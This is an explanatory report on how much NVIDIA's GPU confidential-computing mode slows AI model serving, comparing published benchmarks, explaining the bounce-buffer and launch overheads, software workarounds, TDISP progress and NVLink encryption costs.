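# The performance cost of hardware isolation and memory encryption for AI accelerators, and whether it will be accepted

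## What does confidential mode protect, and how is its cost measured?

Confidential computing protects data while a processor is working on it, using hardware that keeps out the machine's operator and can prove what code it runs. Encryption has long covered files in storage and messages on a network, but a running program needs its data in readable form, and whoever controls the machine can usually read the data too. AI models run on servers with accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs, from NVIDIA) that do nearly all of a model's arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100, from its Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with a confidential mode, and the company's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the mode for the later Blackwell and Rubin generations as well. The mode slows a server down by about 1% in the best published measurements and by more than half in the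 worst. Companies that serve AI models compete on price and speed, so the size of the slowdown, and how much of it engineers can remove, will affect whether they switch the mode on.

### The path of a prompt through an ordinary server

Suppose a user sends a prompt to a model on a rented server. The prompt is encrypted as it travels over the internet, but software on the server decrypts it and stores it as plain text in the memory of the host (the ordinary processor and memory that feed the accelerators). The cloud company's administrators can read it there because they control the host's operating system. So can the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine into virtual machines for different customers. Other customers should not be able to read the prompt, but an attacker who breaks out of his own virtual machine can read whatever the hypervisor can, and a person in the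 data centre with the right equipment can tap the memory modules. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, pass through the same memory when the server loads them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, list the same parties as able to read both prompts and weights.

The prompt travels from host memory to the accelerator over the PCIe link. An eavesdropper could record it there with a PCIe bus analyser, a device that sits between the two ends of the link and quietly records everything sent across it. Engineers use these analysers to debug new chips, and *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) notes that they are common in the industry.

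The prompt then joins the weights in HBM, the high-bandwidth memory mounted in the same package as the accelerator chip. Tapping the wires here is hard because they run inside the package. An administrator could more easily use debugging features that dump the accelerator's memory, or the baseboard management controller, a small second computer on the motherboard that lets technicians control the entire server remotely.

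If a large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, the server splits it over several. They exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between accelerators, and through switch chips that the host's operator configures. The traffic contains intermediate numbers, not the prompt's text, but in its H100 white paper NVIDIA still counts tapping NVLink, like tapping PCIe, as a way to read a customer's data. The answer goes from HBM over the PCIe link into host memory, in plain text again until the server encrypts it for the user.

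### Which part of the path each protection covers

Confidential mode is built on the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area that the hardware enforces. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists three properties of a TEE: even the operating system's kernel cannot access its memory, debugging tools do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running.

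On the host, the TEE is a confidential virtual machine, which Intel implements as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that each such machine has its own temporary key, and that an engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data the machine writes to memory and decrypts data it reads back. This prevents the hypervisor, the host's administrators and anyone with a probe on the memory modules from reading the machine's memory. But the protection covers only the processor and its private memory. An accelerator normally fetches data from host memory directly, without the processor's help, and a confidential virtual machine cannot allow that because it treats every device as untrusted.

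In confidential mode (CC mode in the sources), an accelerator works only with a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its links. When the operator switches it on, the GPU resets, wipes its memory and raises a firewall around itself. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the GPU's firmware then establish a shared secret key. From that point, all data crossing the PCIe link are encrypted and carry a tag that exposes tampering. Because the GPU is not allowed to read the virtual machine's private memory, the data go through a bounce buffer, a shared staging area that anybody on the host can read but that holds only ciphertext. The mode also closes the hardware debugging port and limits the management controller to anonymous health readings. Data in HBM are unencrypted, but access controls keep outsiders from reaching them. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper leaves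 NVLink traffic unencrypted and gives all eight GPUs of a server to one customer, while Blackwell encrypts the traffic.

Attestation lets a remote customer verify from a signed hardware report that these protections are switched on, instead of taking the operator's word for it. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes how this works for a GPU. The factory burns a private signing key into each chip. The GPU uses the key to sign a report on its own state, the host's processor supplies a report on the virtual machine, and a verification service compares both with known good values. The customer releases secrets, such as the key that decrypts the weights, only after this check. Attestation happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests, so the benchmarks hardly cover it. Asad and Grunseid did not measure it.

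Attestation does not yet cover everything. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that on servers with NVIDIA's B300, a Blackwell GPU, a customer can verify the virtual machine and the GPU's mode, but not the program that manages the NVLink switches or the routes that program has set.

NVIDIA promises protection against software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as a tap on the PCIe bus. It excludes sophisticated physical attacks, for which Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip package to probe the HBM inside. It also excludes denial of service, since an operator can always cut the power. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application vulnerabilities among the things that confidential computing does not cover, so a TEE does not protect against flaws in the serving software.

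### Joining an accelerator to a TEE

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring an accelerator inside the protected area, and the choice between them determines what a server has to encrypt.

One approach gives the accelerator its own TEE, with native isolation, encryption and attestation. In the simplest version, only the accelerator has the decryption key, so the host forwards data it cannot read and needs no TEE. In the other version, the host also runs a TEE, where software decrypts the data, processes it, and encrypts it again for the accelerator. NVIDIA's confidential mode works the second way, and Gu and colleagues stress that it cannot operate without a confidential virtual machine. The software that schedules requests runs on the host and needs access to the tokens, so the host's processor must encrypt or decrypt data on every transfer to or from the accelerator.

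The alternative is to attach an accelerator without confidential features to the host's TEE. The hardware or hypervisor can ensure that only the TEE reaches the accelerator, or the whole virtual machine, including the accelerator, can be treated as the TEE. Data then cross the link unencrypted, which should avoid most of the encryption overhead. However, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach "is not airtight", and a bus analyser would defeat it.

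### A user hiding data and a developer hiding weights

Both users and model developers want this protection. A user, such as a hospital with patient records, wants to hide prompts and answers from the cloud company and perhaps from the model's developer. The developer wants to hide the weights from the cloud company or, if the model runs on a client's premises, from the client. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat these as independent aims that each need their own design, though one system can serve both.

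For the user, what matters is where decryption happens. If the provider's ordinary web server decrypts the prompt and hands it to the TEE, the provider has already had it in plain text, and confidential mode further down the path has not hidden it from him. The user gains only if the prompt stays encrypted until it is inside the TEE. One way to arrange this is for the user's software to check the attestation report and encrypt the prompt with a public key that the report contains. For the developer the weak point is the key to the weights. The weights can lie encrypted in ordinary cloud storage, provided that a key service releases the key only to a machine that has passed attestation. (RAND, a research institute, recommends confidential computing for the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.)

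NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 describes three settings for confidential mode: off, on, and a variant for software developers that keeps the encryption but re-enables the performance counters. No setting encrypts only the weights, which normally cross the PCIe link once, when the server loads the model. A model developer who is worried only about theft of the weights must therefore also accept the slowdown from encrypting every later prompt and answer.

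### What there is to measure

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, in a burst of computation that ends with the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each depending on the last. The accelerator stores intermediate results for the text so far, called keys and values, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each token.

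The host directs all of this. It sends the accelerator a command, called a kernel launch, for each function the accelerator is to run. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, put the number at hundreds to thousands of launches per step. They write for Tinfoil, which sells confidential inference and so incurs the slowdown itself.

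Three quantities describe how fast such a server is. Throughput is the number of tokens it produces per second, usually summed over all the requests it is serving together. Time to first token is the wait before an answer begins, most of which is prefill. Time per output token is the average interval between later tokens and depends on decode; Verma and Drean call it inter-token latency. Users notice the two waits, while the operator's cost per token depends on throughput, because an accelerator costs the same per hour however many tokens it produces.

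### One slowdown, two percentages

Strictly speaking, overhead is the throughput lost when confidential mode is on, as a percentage of the same system's throughput with it off. Many published figures measure something else, and the difference is large enough to mislead readers.

Asad and Grunseid ran a small language model on one B200, a Blackwell GPU, with eight requests in progress at a time. Throughput was 1,772 tokens a second with confidential mode off and 1,179 with it on, an overhead of 33% (593/1,772). Each decode step yields one token for each of the eight requests, so a step took 8/1,772 of a second, or 4.51 milliseconds, with the mode off and 6.79 milliseconds with it on. The 33% loss of throughput therefore corresponds to a 50% increase in step time. In general, if each step takes *r* times as long, the overhead is 1 − 1/*r*.

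Both the 33% and the 50% are correct. An operator who wants to restore the original output needs 1.5 times as many accelerators, so the 50% is the useful figure for deciding how many to buy. But Asad and Grunseid call both kinds of figure "the tax", which makes their results misleading to compare directly. They report about 50% for this run, on the serving program vLLM, and 39% for a different model on another program, SGLang, whose throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second. Measured as lost throughput, the vLLM result is the smaller of the two, at 33% against 39%.

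Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, state their formula, but it divides the lost throughput by throughput in confidential mode instead of by the baseline. For Mistral-7B, throughput fell from 1,458.65 to 1,239.26 tokens a second. They write that it "drops by 17.7%", but the drop is 15.0% when measured from the baseline. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report a drop of 21.1%, which is 17.5% when measured from the baseline.

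Latency overhead can also exceed 100%, unlike throughput loss. In the worst case in one series of tests by Verma and Drean, with a single short request on eight B300s, the interval between tokens grew by 118%, while the server kept 52% of its decode throughput, an overhead of 48%. That is a heavy loss, but readers who see the 118% figure first will probably overestimate it.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

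To isolate the overhead of protection, a benchmark should change only the protection and keep the machine, model, software and load the same. Asad and Grunseid come close to this. Their paired runs use the same disks, the same copy of the model and the same GPUs, and differ only in the GPU's confidential setting and in whether the virtual machine runs under TDX. Verma and Drean also switch both together. Such results measure the combined overhead, and cannot by themselves show how much comes from Intel's part and how much from NVIDIA's. Asad and Grunseid's baseline is an ordinary virtual machine, as is NVIDIA's in its own benchmark, so a company that now runs its models directly on the hardware would also incur any overhead from virtualisation.

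A tester can try to hold the load constant by sending requests at a fixed rate, or by keeping a fixed number in progress and starting a new one whenever one finishes. Wang and colleagues did both, and their results with the second method show that time to first token can be misleading. With 32 requests in progress, Qwen3-30B-A3B took a median of 20.8 seconds to begin an answer in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. The gap was sevenfold because the confidential server had reached its limit and requests were queuing, while the ordinary server still had room. At 40 and 50 requests, with both servers near their limits, the gap was 9.7%. Mistral-7B at moderate load even began its answers 19% to 23% sooner in confidential mode, although its throughput was lower. Time to first token is therefore a poor measure of overhead unless it is reported with throughput at the same load.

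Experimental error also affects these measurements. Asad and Grunseid measured a 16% penalty in one early, uncontrolled run of a workload whose true penalty was 2%, because earlier programs had left the GPU in a bad state. They then rebooted before every measurement, but single runs in one of their test series still varied by about two percentage points, which is as large as the smallest reported overheads. Yin and Wang had the B300 machines for a limited time and mostly ran each test once, so they base their claims on large effects.

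Confidential mode also makes performance harder to measure. It disables the GPU's profiling tools and restricts its fine-grained timers, since an attacker could use either to infer what the chip is computing. Asad and Grunseid found that the standard timing function can return negative durations in this mode, so they used total throughput and a separate clock register on the GPU instead. To trace individual commands, they had to turn on a debugging mode that adds its own slowdown, so they used those runs only to find where the time goes and measured throughput in separate runs.

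## Why does the link between processor and accelerator slow text generation?

Confidential mode barely slows the accelerator's arithmetic. Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed with the mode on. When they recorded 96,000 multiplications as a single command, so that the host had nothing to do between them, the run took 7.04 seconds instead of 7.03. But when the same machine served a language model with 128 requests in progress, its throughput fell by 26%. Most of the lost time goes into exchanges between the host and the accelerator, which text generation repeats for every token.

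### One decode step with the mode off

In a serving program such as vLLM or SGLang, a scheduler on the host decides what the accelerator will compute next. Suppose 128 requests are in progress.

The scheduler first copies short lists of numbers to the accelerator, which specify where each request's data belong and how to choose its next token. Yin and Wang found six such copies per step in vLLM. The host then writes each kernel launch into a queue in its own memory. The accelerator reads the queue by direct memory access (DMA), without help from the host's processor. It runs the layers of the model, selects the tokens and copies them back to the host. This readback is only about 512 bytes for all 128 requests.

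None of this need add much delay if the host works ahead. In CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, most commands are asynchronous: the host queues a command and moves on before the accelerator has carried it out. Verma and Drean describe a scheduler that requests the readback and, while the accelerator is still finishing the current step, prepares the next one, queues its launches and handles new requests. The scheduler waits for the tokens only when it needs them. On a well-tuned server, the accelerator nearly always has another command in its queue.

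### What confidential mode changes

With the mode on, a launch has to cross an encrypted channel to a microcontroller on the GPU that receives the host's commands. Asad and Grunseid found that this raised the time per launch on a B200 from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds, or about 4.6 times as long. They print the increase as "3.5×", which is the added 12 microseconds divided by the original time. A bare synchronisation, in which the host only checks that the GPU has finished, took the same time as before. Verma and Drean measured launches 3.5 times as long on a B300 and about twice as long on Hopper.

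Launches become slower still when one virtual machine holds several Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 microseconds per launch with eight GPUs. Verma and Drean saw launch time jump between one GPU and two. They could not explain the jump, which did not occur on Hopper.

Copies in both directions go through the bounce buffer, and the host's processor does its share of the encryption and decryption in software. Verma and Drean give SWIOTLB, a general facility of the Linux kernel, as an example. But Asad and Grunseid traced the kernel and found that SWIOTLB handled only disk and network traffic, while NVIDIA's driver managed separate buffers for the GPU.

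Even a small copy needs all of this preparation. Asad and Grunseid moved 4 KB blocks at 0.13 GB/s, or about 30 microseconds a block, of which encryption took only 3 to 6. Yin and Wang measured 40 microseconds for a 32-byte readback, compared with 17 with the mode off. For copies to the accelerator, they infer a much higher fixed overhead of roughly 330 microseconds. This figure is less certain than the others because they inferred it from timings inside the virtual machine and could not trace the driver.

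Copies also stop overlapping. A CUDA program can open several streams, which are separate queues of commands that the accelerator may work through at the same time. When Yin and Wang spread their 32-byte readbacks over sixteen streams, the time per copy fell from 17 to 13 microseconds with the mode off but stayed at about 40 with it on. They connect this with a system-wide limit on the number of secure copy channels, described in NVIDIA's operations guide.

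The most damaging change is that copies are no longer asynchronous. CUDA still lets a programmer mark a copy as non-blocking, but the call does not return until the driver has finished its work on the bounce buffer. While the scheduler waits to read back the results of one step, it cannot prepare the next, and the accelerator runs out of commands. Verma and Drean stress that decrypting a few tokens is quick. The wait is harmful because it falls in the middle of a loop that the scheduler repeats for every token.

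| Operation | Accelerator | Mode off | Mode on | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication (trillion operations/s) | B300 | 1,573.7 | 1,569.8 | Yin and Wang |
| Large copies, host to accelerator | B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| Large copies, accelerator to host | B300 | 57.4 GB/s | 12.1 GB/s | Yin and Wang |
| One kernel launch | B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | Asad and Grunseid |
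| One kernel launch | B300 | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | Verma and Drean |
| Bare synchronisation | B200 | 1.62 µs | 1.67 µs | Asad and Grunseid |

Decode slows down because it takes time to set up each exchange and then wait for it. The fall in bandwidth for large copies hardly matters to decode, since 512 bytes take less than a tenth of a microsecond at 12 GB/s, though it matters a great deal when a server loads a model or moves a cache. Encryption itself also takes little time. Asad and Grunseid found that it took 0.5% of a processor core's time during decode, and Yin and Wang lost only 3.4% of transfer bandwidth when they disabled the processor's widest encryption instructions.

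### How small charges add up to milliseconds

In the run with eight requests in progress, where Asad and Grunseid saw the step lengthen from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, they attribute the whole increase to launches. vLLM records most of a decode step in advance as CUDA graphs, sequences of launches that the host can start with one command. But it interrupts the recording at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Asad and Grunseid put the number of commands that remain at about 185 per step, so the expected increase is

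185 launches × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms,

which is close to the measured 2.28. They support the figure of 185 by dividing the measured increase by 12 microseconds, however, so the match is weaker evidence than an independent count of launches would have been.

A fixed delay per step matters less as the step gets longer. If an ordinary step takes *T* and confidential mode adds a fixed time *F*, the overhead is *F*/(*T* + *F*). If *F* is 2.2 milliseconds and *T* is 4.5, the overhead is 33%. When a server handles more requests at once, each step takes longer because the accelerator has more arithmetic to do and more of the KV cache to read. The number of launches stays about the same, so *F* does too. If *T* rises to 15 milliseconds, the overhead drops to 13%. Asad and Grunseid project roughly this overhead for production loads, expressed as a 15% longer step, but they did not measure it.

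They did measure the pattern on another model, Nemotron-3-Super-120B, where the fixed delay was much smaller. Confidential mode added 0.33 milliseconds to the average interval between tokens with 16 requests in progress, 0.35 with 32 and 0.36 with 64. Over the same range, the interval without confidential mode grew from 12.4 to 21.8 milliseconds, so the overhead fell from 2.8% to 1.7%.

Faster accelerators have the opposite effect, since they shorten *T* but not *F*. Yin and Wang lost about 10% of throughput on an RTX Pro 6000, a slower Blackwell card, and about 26% on the B300 with the same model and load. The comparison is rough because the two cards needed different versions of vLLM. If it holds, the same fixed overhead will take a larger share of throughput with each new generation of accelerators, unless NVIDIA also reduces that overhead.

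### Launches or blocked copies?

Some slowdowns do not shrink as the batch grows, which launches cannot easily explain. When Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B on an unmodified copy of SGLang, the overhead was 34.4% with 16 requests in progress, 34.6% with 32 and 38.9% with 64. At 64 requests the GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74%, and its power draw fell from 687 to 543 watts, so it was evidently idle for part of every step. They say the scheduler was blocked in the readback and could not queue the next step in time, which is also Verma and Drean's explanation for vLLM. NVIDIA describes the same effect but calls the slower submission of work "often the larger factor".

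Yin and Wang looked for the cause in traffic going the other way, from host to accelerator. They profiled vLLM on one B300 as it ran Qwen3.6-27B with 128 requests in progress, where the interval between tokens rose from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. Nearly all of the extra time was in operations where the program allocates fresh host memory and copies it to the accelerator. The average time for these operations rose from 32 to 1,389 microseconds. The 1,138 such calls in the profile accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost, or, at six calls per step, about 8.1 of the 8.7 milliseconds added. Copies into memory that the program had already allocated slowed only from 25 to 31 microseconds.

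Yin and Wang tried reusing the memory, merging some of the copies, removing the extra streams and recording the whole step as one CUDA graph. None of these changes shortened the interval by more than about a millisecond. Only ending the overlap between one step and the next did. This suggests that the copies spent most of their average 1,389 microseconds waiting behind other traffic, which would also explain why that average was four times the 330-microsecond overhead that Yin and Wang infer for a single copy.

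Yin and Wang conclude that launches did not cause the slowdown, but one of their two arguments fails. They cite the run of 96,000 chained multiplications, which the host started with a single command, so it could not show how much time launches add. Their other argument is that switching off CUDA graphs slowed the server equally whether the mode was on or off. The other two groups, however, found that switching off graphs increased the mode's overhead on vLLM. Verma and Drean's decode overhead rose by 25 to 35 percentage points, and Asad and Grunseid's overhead rose from 33% to 48%.

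Their result without overlapping steps is much better evidence. In that setting, confidential mode lengthened the interval between tokens by just 0.36 milliseconds, from 26.56 to 26.92. If 185 launches had each held up the accelerator by 12 microseconds, the increase would have been about 2.2 milliseconds. The figure is also almost identical to what Asad and Grunseid measured on Nemotron, a model for which SGLang cannot overlap steps because each one depends on the state left by the last. The models, GPUs and serving programs were all different, and yet both pairs of authors found that the mode added about a third of a millisecond when there was no overlap to lose. (Asad and Grunseid put the remaining cost on Nemotron down to 11 microseconds of encryption set-up, which is some thirty times too little.)

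The most likely explanation for the difference is that kernel launches matter on a lightly loaded server, while blocked copies matter on a busy one. With 128 requests in progress, each kernel may run long enough for the host to queue several more, even at 15 microseconds per launch. With eight requests, the kernels are short, so the accelerator finishes them and waits for the host to launch more.

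The evidence for the lightly loaded case is weaker than it looks, because copies could explain Asad and Grunseid's result almost as well as launches. Six copies at 330 microseconds each would add 2.0 milliseconds to a step, while 185 launches at 12 microseconds each would add 2.2. Asad and Grunseid also later cite the same vLLM run as an example of what happens without an asynchronous readback. Recording the entire step could settle the matter, because it reduces the launches to a handful but leaves the copies in place. Yin and Wang did this with 128 requests and saw slightly worse performance, but neither paper reports the test with eight requests.

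Differences in software account for much of the rest. On Blackwell, Verma and Drean found that confidential mode lengthened the interval between tokens by about 1% with a serving program that NVIDIA had adapted to that mode, and by about 30% with vLLM even under heavy load. All three groups agree that the accelerator computes at full speed and that the number of exchanges matters more than their size. Speculative decoding, in which a server guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, is meant to save time, but it adds round trips between host and accelerator. In Verma and Drean's tests on a single Blackwell GPU, it raised the slowdown from between 21% and 26% to as much as 70%.

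### Recording launches in advance

A CUDA graph replaces a long sequence of launches with one command. Asad and Grunseid tested it on an artificial decode step, without any serving program. The step had 36 layers of five matrix multiplications each and a final output stage, or 181 launches in all.

| Artificial decode step on a B200 | Mode off | Mode on | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each launch sent separately | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.4 |
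| Whole step recorded as one graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 |

In this test, graphs make a large difference on a confidential server but little on an ordinary one. The added 3.7 milliseconds in the first row is about 20 microseconds per launch. That is well above the 12 microseconds in Asad and Grunseid's formula, so their figure is better treated as a minimum.

Real servers do not reach 1.04 so easily. vLLM interrupts its graphs at the attention layers, which leaves many commands outside them, and recording the full step did not help Yin and Wang's busy server, where launches were not the bottleneck. NVIDIA also lists CUDA graphs for prefill, which SGLang now supports, as an optimisation for confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid found that these graphs cut the wait for the first token by about two-thirds with 16 requests in progress. But the saving was practically the same with confidential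 mode off, so the graphs do not narrow the gap between running with the mode on and off.

An operator should never run a confidential server without graphs. vLLM uses them by default, but some research tools cannot use them. Verma and Drean give the example of software for inspecting a model's internal states.

### Running one step at a time

Overlapping steps brings no benefit when copies block, so Yin and Wang tried turning the overlap off with a vLLM option. The host then finishes a step and waits for its tokens to be read back before preparing the next one. With Qwen3.6-27B and 128 requests in progress, they measured the following throughput in tokens per second.

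| Scheduling in vLLM | Mode off | Mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapped steps (the default) | 4,522 | 3,550 |
| One step at a time | 4,153 | 4,104 |

The option restored 554 of the 972 tokens per second lost in confidential mode, or 57%. An optimisation that shortens each step by about 3 milliseconds on an ordinary server had been lengthening it by about 4 milliseconds on the confidential one.

Yin and Wang also point out that the two modes differ by only about 1% when steps run one at a time, without overlap. This helps identify the cause, but it is the wrong comparison for a buyer, because no operator who cares about speed would run an ordinary server with overlap switched off. Relative to the ordinary server's best setting, the overhead falls from 21.5% to 9.2%.

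The size of the gain is also uncertain. In a separate series of runs, also at 128 requests, the option restored 227 of the 1,024 tokens per second lost, or 22%. At 512 requests it restored none. On an H200 with the mode on, overlapped and non-overlapped scheduling performed about equally well, so the default setting neither helped nor hurt there. The option is easy to try, but results will vary with the load.

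### Moving the wait to another thread

A better solution keeps the overlap by moving the readback to a worker thread, a second line of execution in the same program. The copy still blocks the worker, but the scheduler continues to prepare and launch the next step. It collects the tokens from the worker when it needs them.

Yin and Wang wrote such a patch for vLLM in about 30 lines. With 512 requests in progress on a B300, it raised throughput in confidential mode from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, while the ordinary server reached 6,020. The patch therefore closed about half of the gap. Yin and Wang describe it as closing up to 92%, but that figure is the patched confidential server's throughput as a share of the ordinary server's. They could not repeat the measurement. A version for the H200 improved throughput by 6% to 7%.

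Asad and Grunseid report recovering more of the lost throughput with SGLang, using a set of patches. The most important is the worker thread. Without the patches, Qwen3-8B on a single B200 lost 34% to 39% of its throughput. With them, Qwen2.5-72B lost at most 0.6% at loads of 1 to 32 requests, with 1,024-token prompts and 256-token answers. In ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

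These are different models, and the comparison overstates the effect of the patches. A model with 72 billion parameters takes longer over each step than one with 8 billion, so it would probably have lost less even without them. Asad and Grunseid make a more direct comparison elsewhere in the paper. The worker thread reduced the time per output token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which they say matches the ordinary server. They do not name the model, but the times are close to those they measured for Qwen3-8B (8.28 milliseconds with the mode on and 5.48 with it off). The worker thread therefore seems to remove most of the loss on a single GPU, even for a small model, although "under 1%" may not apply to every model.

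Pinned memory is host memory that a program locks in place so that the accelerator can read it by direct memory access (DMA). It is normally the fast way to transfer data, but in confidential mode it can be slower than ordinary memory. On a B300, Verma and Drean found that turning the mode on cut pinned transfers from 55.7 GB/s to between 4 and 11 GB/s, while transfers using ordinary memory ran at 15.0 GB/s. NVIDIA's serving program TensorRT-LLM therefore now uses ordinary memory for some of these copies when the mode is on.

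Unreliable timers can also slow text generation. Serving software often contains several versions of a kernel and times them to pick the fastest, so a bad measurement can make it choose a slow version and keep using it. NVIDIA's patch to FlashInfer, a library of kernels for language models, replaces the standard timers with the GPU's clock register.

How much performance an operator loses therefore depends on the serving program and its version. According to Verma and Drean, TensorRT-LLM and NVIDIA's patched SGLang use a worker thread for the readback, but Asad and Grunseid found in June 2026 that this change was not yet standard in released serving software. Verma and Drean have begun to adapt vLLM and report cutting the overhead for one model by 40% in some experiments. They expect NVIDIA to build some of these fixes into later drivers, which would let operators run unmodified software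 without the largest of the avoidable losses.

### Replacing the bounce buffer with TDISP

All of these changes work around the bounce buffer. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol), a standard within the PCIe specification, is meant to make it unnecessary. Under TDISP, a confidential virtual machine first checks the identity and configuration of a device such as a GPU. If it accepts the device, the device may read and write the machine's private memory directly, and hardware at both ends of the PCIe link encrypts the traffic. Intel's implementation is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Sources also use the general term TEE-IO.

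The bookkeeping data and sampled tokens in a decode step could then travel by DMA again. The host's processor would no longer encrypt them in software, and copies could again run in the background while the scheduler worked on the next step. AMD mentions possible gains in I/O performance, and Verma and Drean expect the remaining gap to close substantially.

No one has published measurements of language-model serving over TDISP that could test this. The effect on launches is particularly hard to predict because their overhead arises in the encrypted command channel and the GPU's own firmware. The design is closed, so outsiders can't easily tell whether NVIDIA could simplify that channel once the GPU has direct access to private memory.

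Intel has announced hardware support for TDX Connect on many of its Xeon 6 processors. AnandP wrote in *Announcing Intel® TDX Connect Support on Intel® Xeon® 6* that NVIDIA planned to support TEE-IO on Blackwell and that Microsoft would bring TDX Connect to future Azure machines. AnandP expected operating systems and devices to be ready later in 2025 at the earliest. SecurityWeek's *Intel TDX Connect Bridges the CPU-GPU Security Gap* noted that neither NVIDIA nor Microsoft had given a date. In *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, a joint Intel and NVIDIA article, Ferron-Jones and Middleton call both companies' hardware "architecturally prepared" for TDX Connect and present bounce buffers as the solution for now.

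The missing piece is largely software, above all in Linux, which runs most of these servers. The developers have divided the work into stages, which Kardashevskiy (2026), in *[PATCH kernel 0/9] PCI/TSM*, lists as follows:

1. encrypting the PCIe link
2. letting a virtual machine lock and accept a device
3. enabling secure DMA
4. attesting the device

Only secure DMA would remove the bounce buffer. Encrypting the link protects against someone tapping the wires, but the host still has to stage every copy in that buffer as long as the accelerator isn't allowed to read private memory.

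By the spring of 2026 Linux was still some way from that point. In December 2025 Williams (2025), in *[GIT PULL] PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, asked Linus Torvalds to merge the common code for link encryption, along with the implementation from one of three vendors. The merge text leaves the complete TDISP procedure to the next phase of work. Kardashevskiy's February 2026 patches for AMD processors cover the stage of locking and accepting devices. A month later Xu (2026), in *PCI/TSM*, submitted Intel's code for link encryption alone, aiming for kernel version 7.1, a target he called "quite aggressive".

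As of October 2026, there is no public sign that any platform offers customers TDISP for accelerators, although the latest direct evidence dates from June. That month, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their server, which combined a Xeon 6 processor with Blackwell GPUs, the same pairing that Intel's announcement covered.

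## What does encrypting traffic between accelerators cost?

TDISP covers only the link between host and accelerator. A model too large for one accelerator also depends on the links between accelerators. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B has 397 billion parameters, which take up about 397 GB at one byte each. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the model needs at least three GPUs, and in practice four or eight to leave room for the KV cache. How much data these GPUs exchange over NVLink depends on how engineers split the model.

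### What the accelerators send one another

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across GPUs. An operation called an all-reduce then adds their partial results and gives each GPU the total. Verma and Drean count two all-reduces per layer, so a model with 60 layers needs 120 for each decode step.

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method for adding up data across GPUs, which arranges them in a ring. With *n* GPUs, each cuts its data into *n* chunks and passes one chunk at a time to its neighbour. Adding up the chunks takes *n* − 1 rounds and distributing the totals takes another *n* − 1, so four GPUs need 6 rounds and eight need 14. Each GPU sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the data, which is 1.5 times with four GPUs and 1.75 times with eight. Going from four to eight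 therefore adds only 17% to what each GPU sends but more than doubles the number of rounds. As the number of GPUs grows, the time lost to a fixed delay per message grows faster than the time lost to reduced bandwidth.

Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks (the experts) and each token uses only a few of them. Different GPUs hold different experts, and the server sends each token's numbers to the GPUs that hold its experts and back, in an exchange called an all-to-all. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a run of consecutive layers, so data cross NVLink only between one run and the next. With data parallelism, each GPU or group of GPUs has its own copy of the model. The copies exchange nothing when serving requests, but in training they must combine their gradients, the corrections each has computed for the weights.

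### Whole servers on Hopper, partitions on Blackwell

When NVIDIA released Protected PCIe, its multi-GPU mode for Hopper, it said it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. According to a reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a physical attacker could read NVLink traffic, although tapping a proprietary link is harder than tapping PCIe. The reply calls the design "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security", made to meet customer demand. If that is right, customers who wanted confidential computing still preferred speed to complete protection.

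A study by Lee and colleagues suggests how much encryption might have slowed training without dedicated hardware. In their data-parallel training setup, the sender encrypted every message between GPUs and the receiver decrypted it. With four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, an older language model. Combining many small messages into fewer large ones reduced the GPT-2-XL figure to 3.03. Verma and Drean point out that the study used emulated drivers, so these numbers do not describe any NVIDIA product.

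Without encryption, Hopper has to isolate customers by giving each a whole server, so one who needs two linked GPUs must pay for eight, or four times as many as he uses. No throughput benchmark counts this, but it is a larger expense than any slowdown measured on Hopper. (Customers can also rent a single GPU in confidential mode, without NVLink.)

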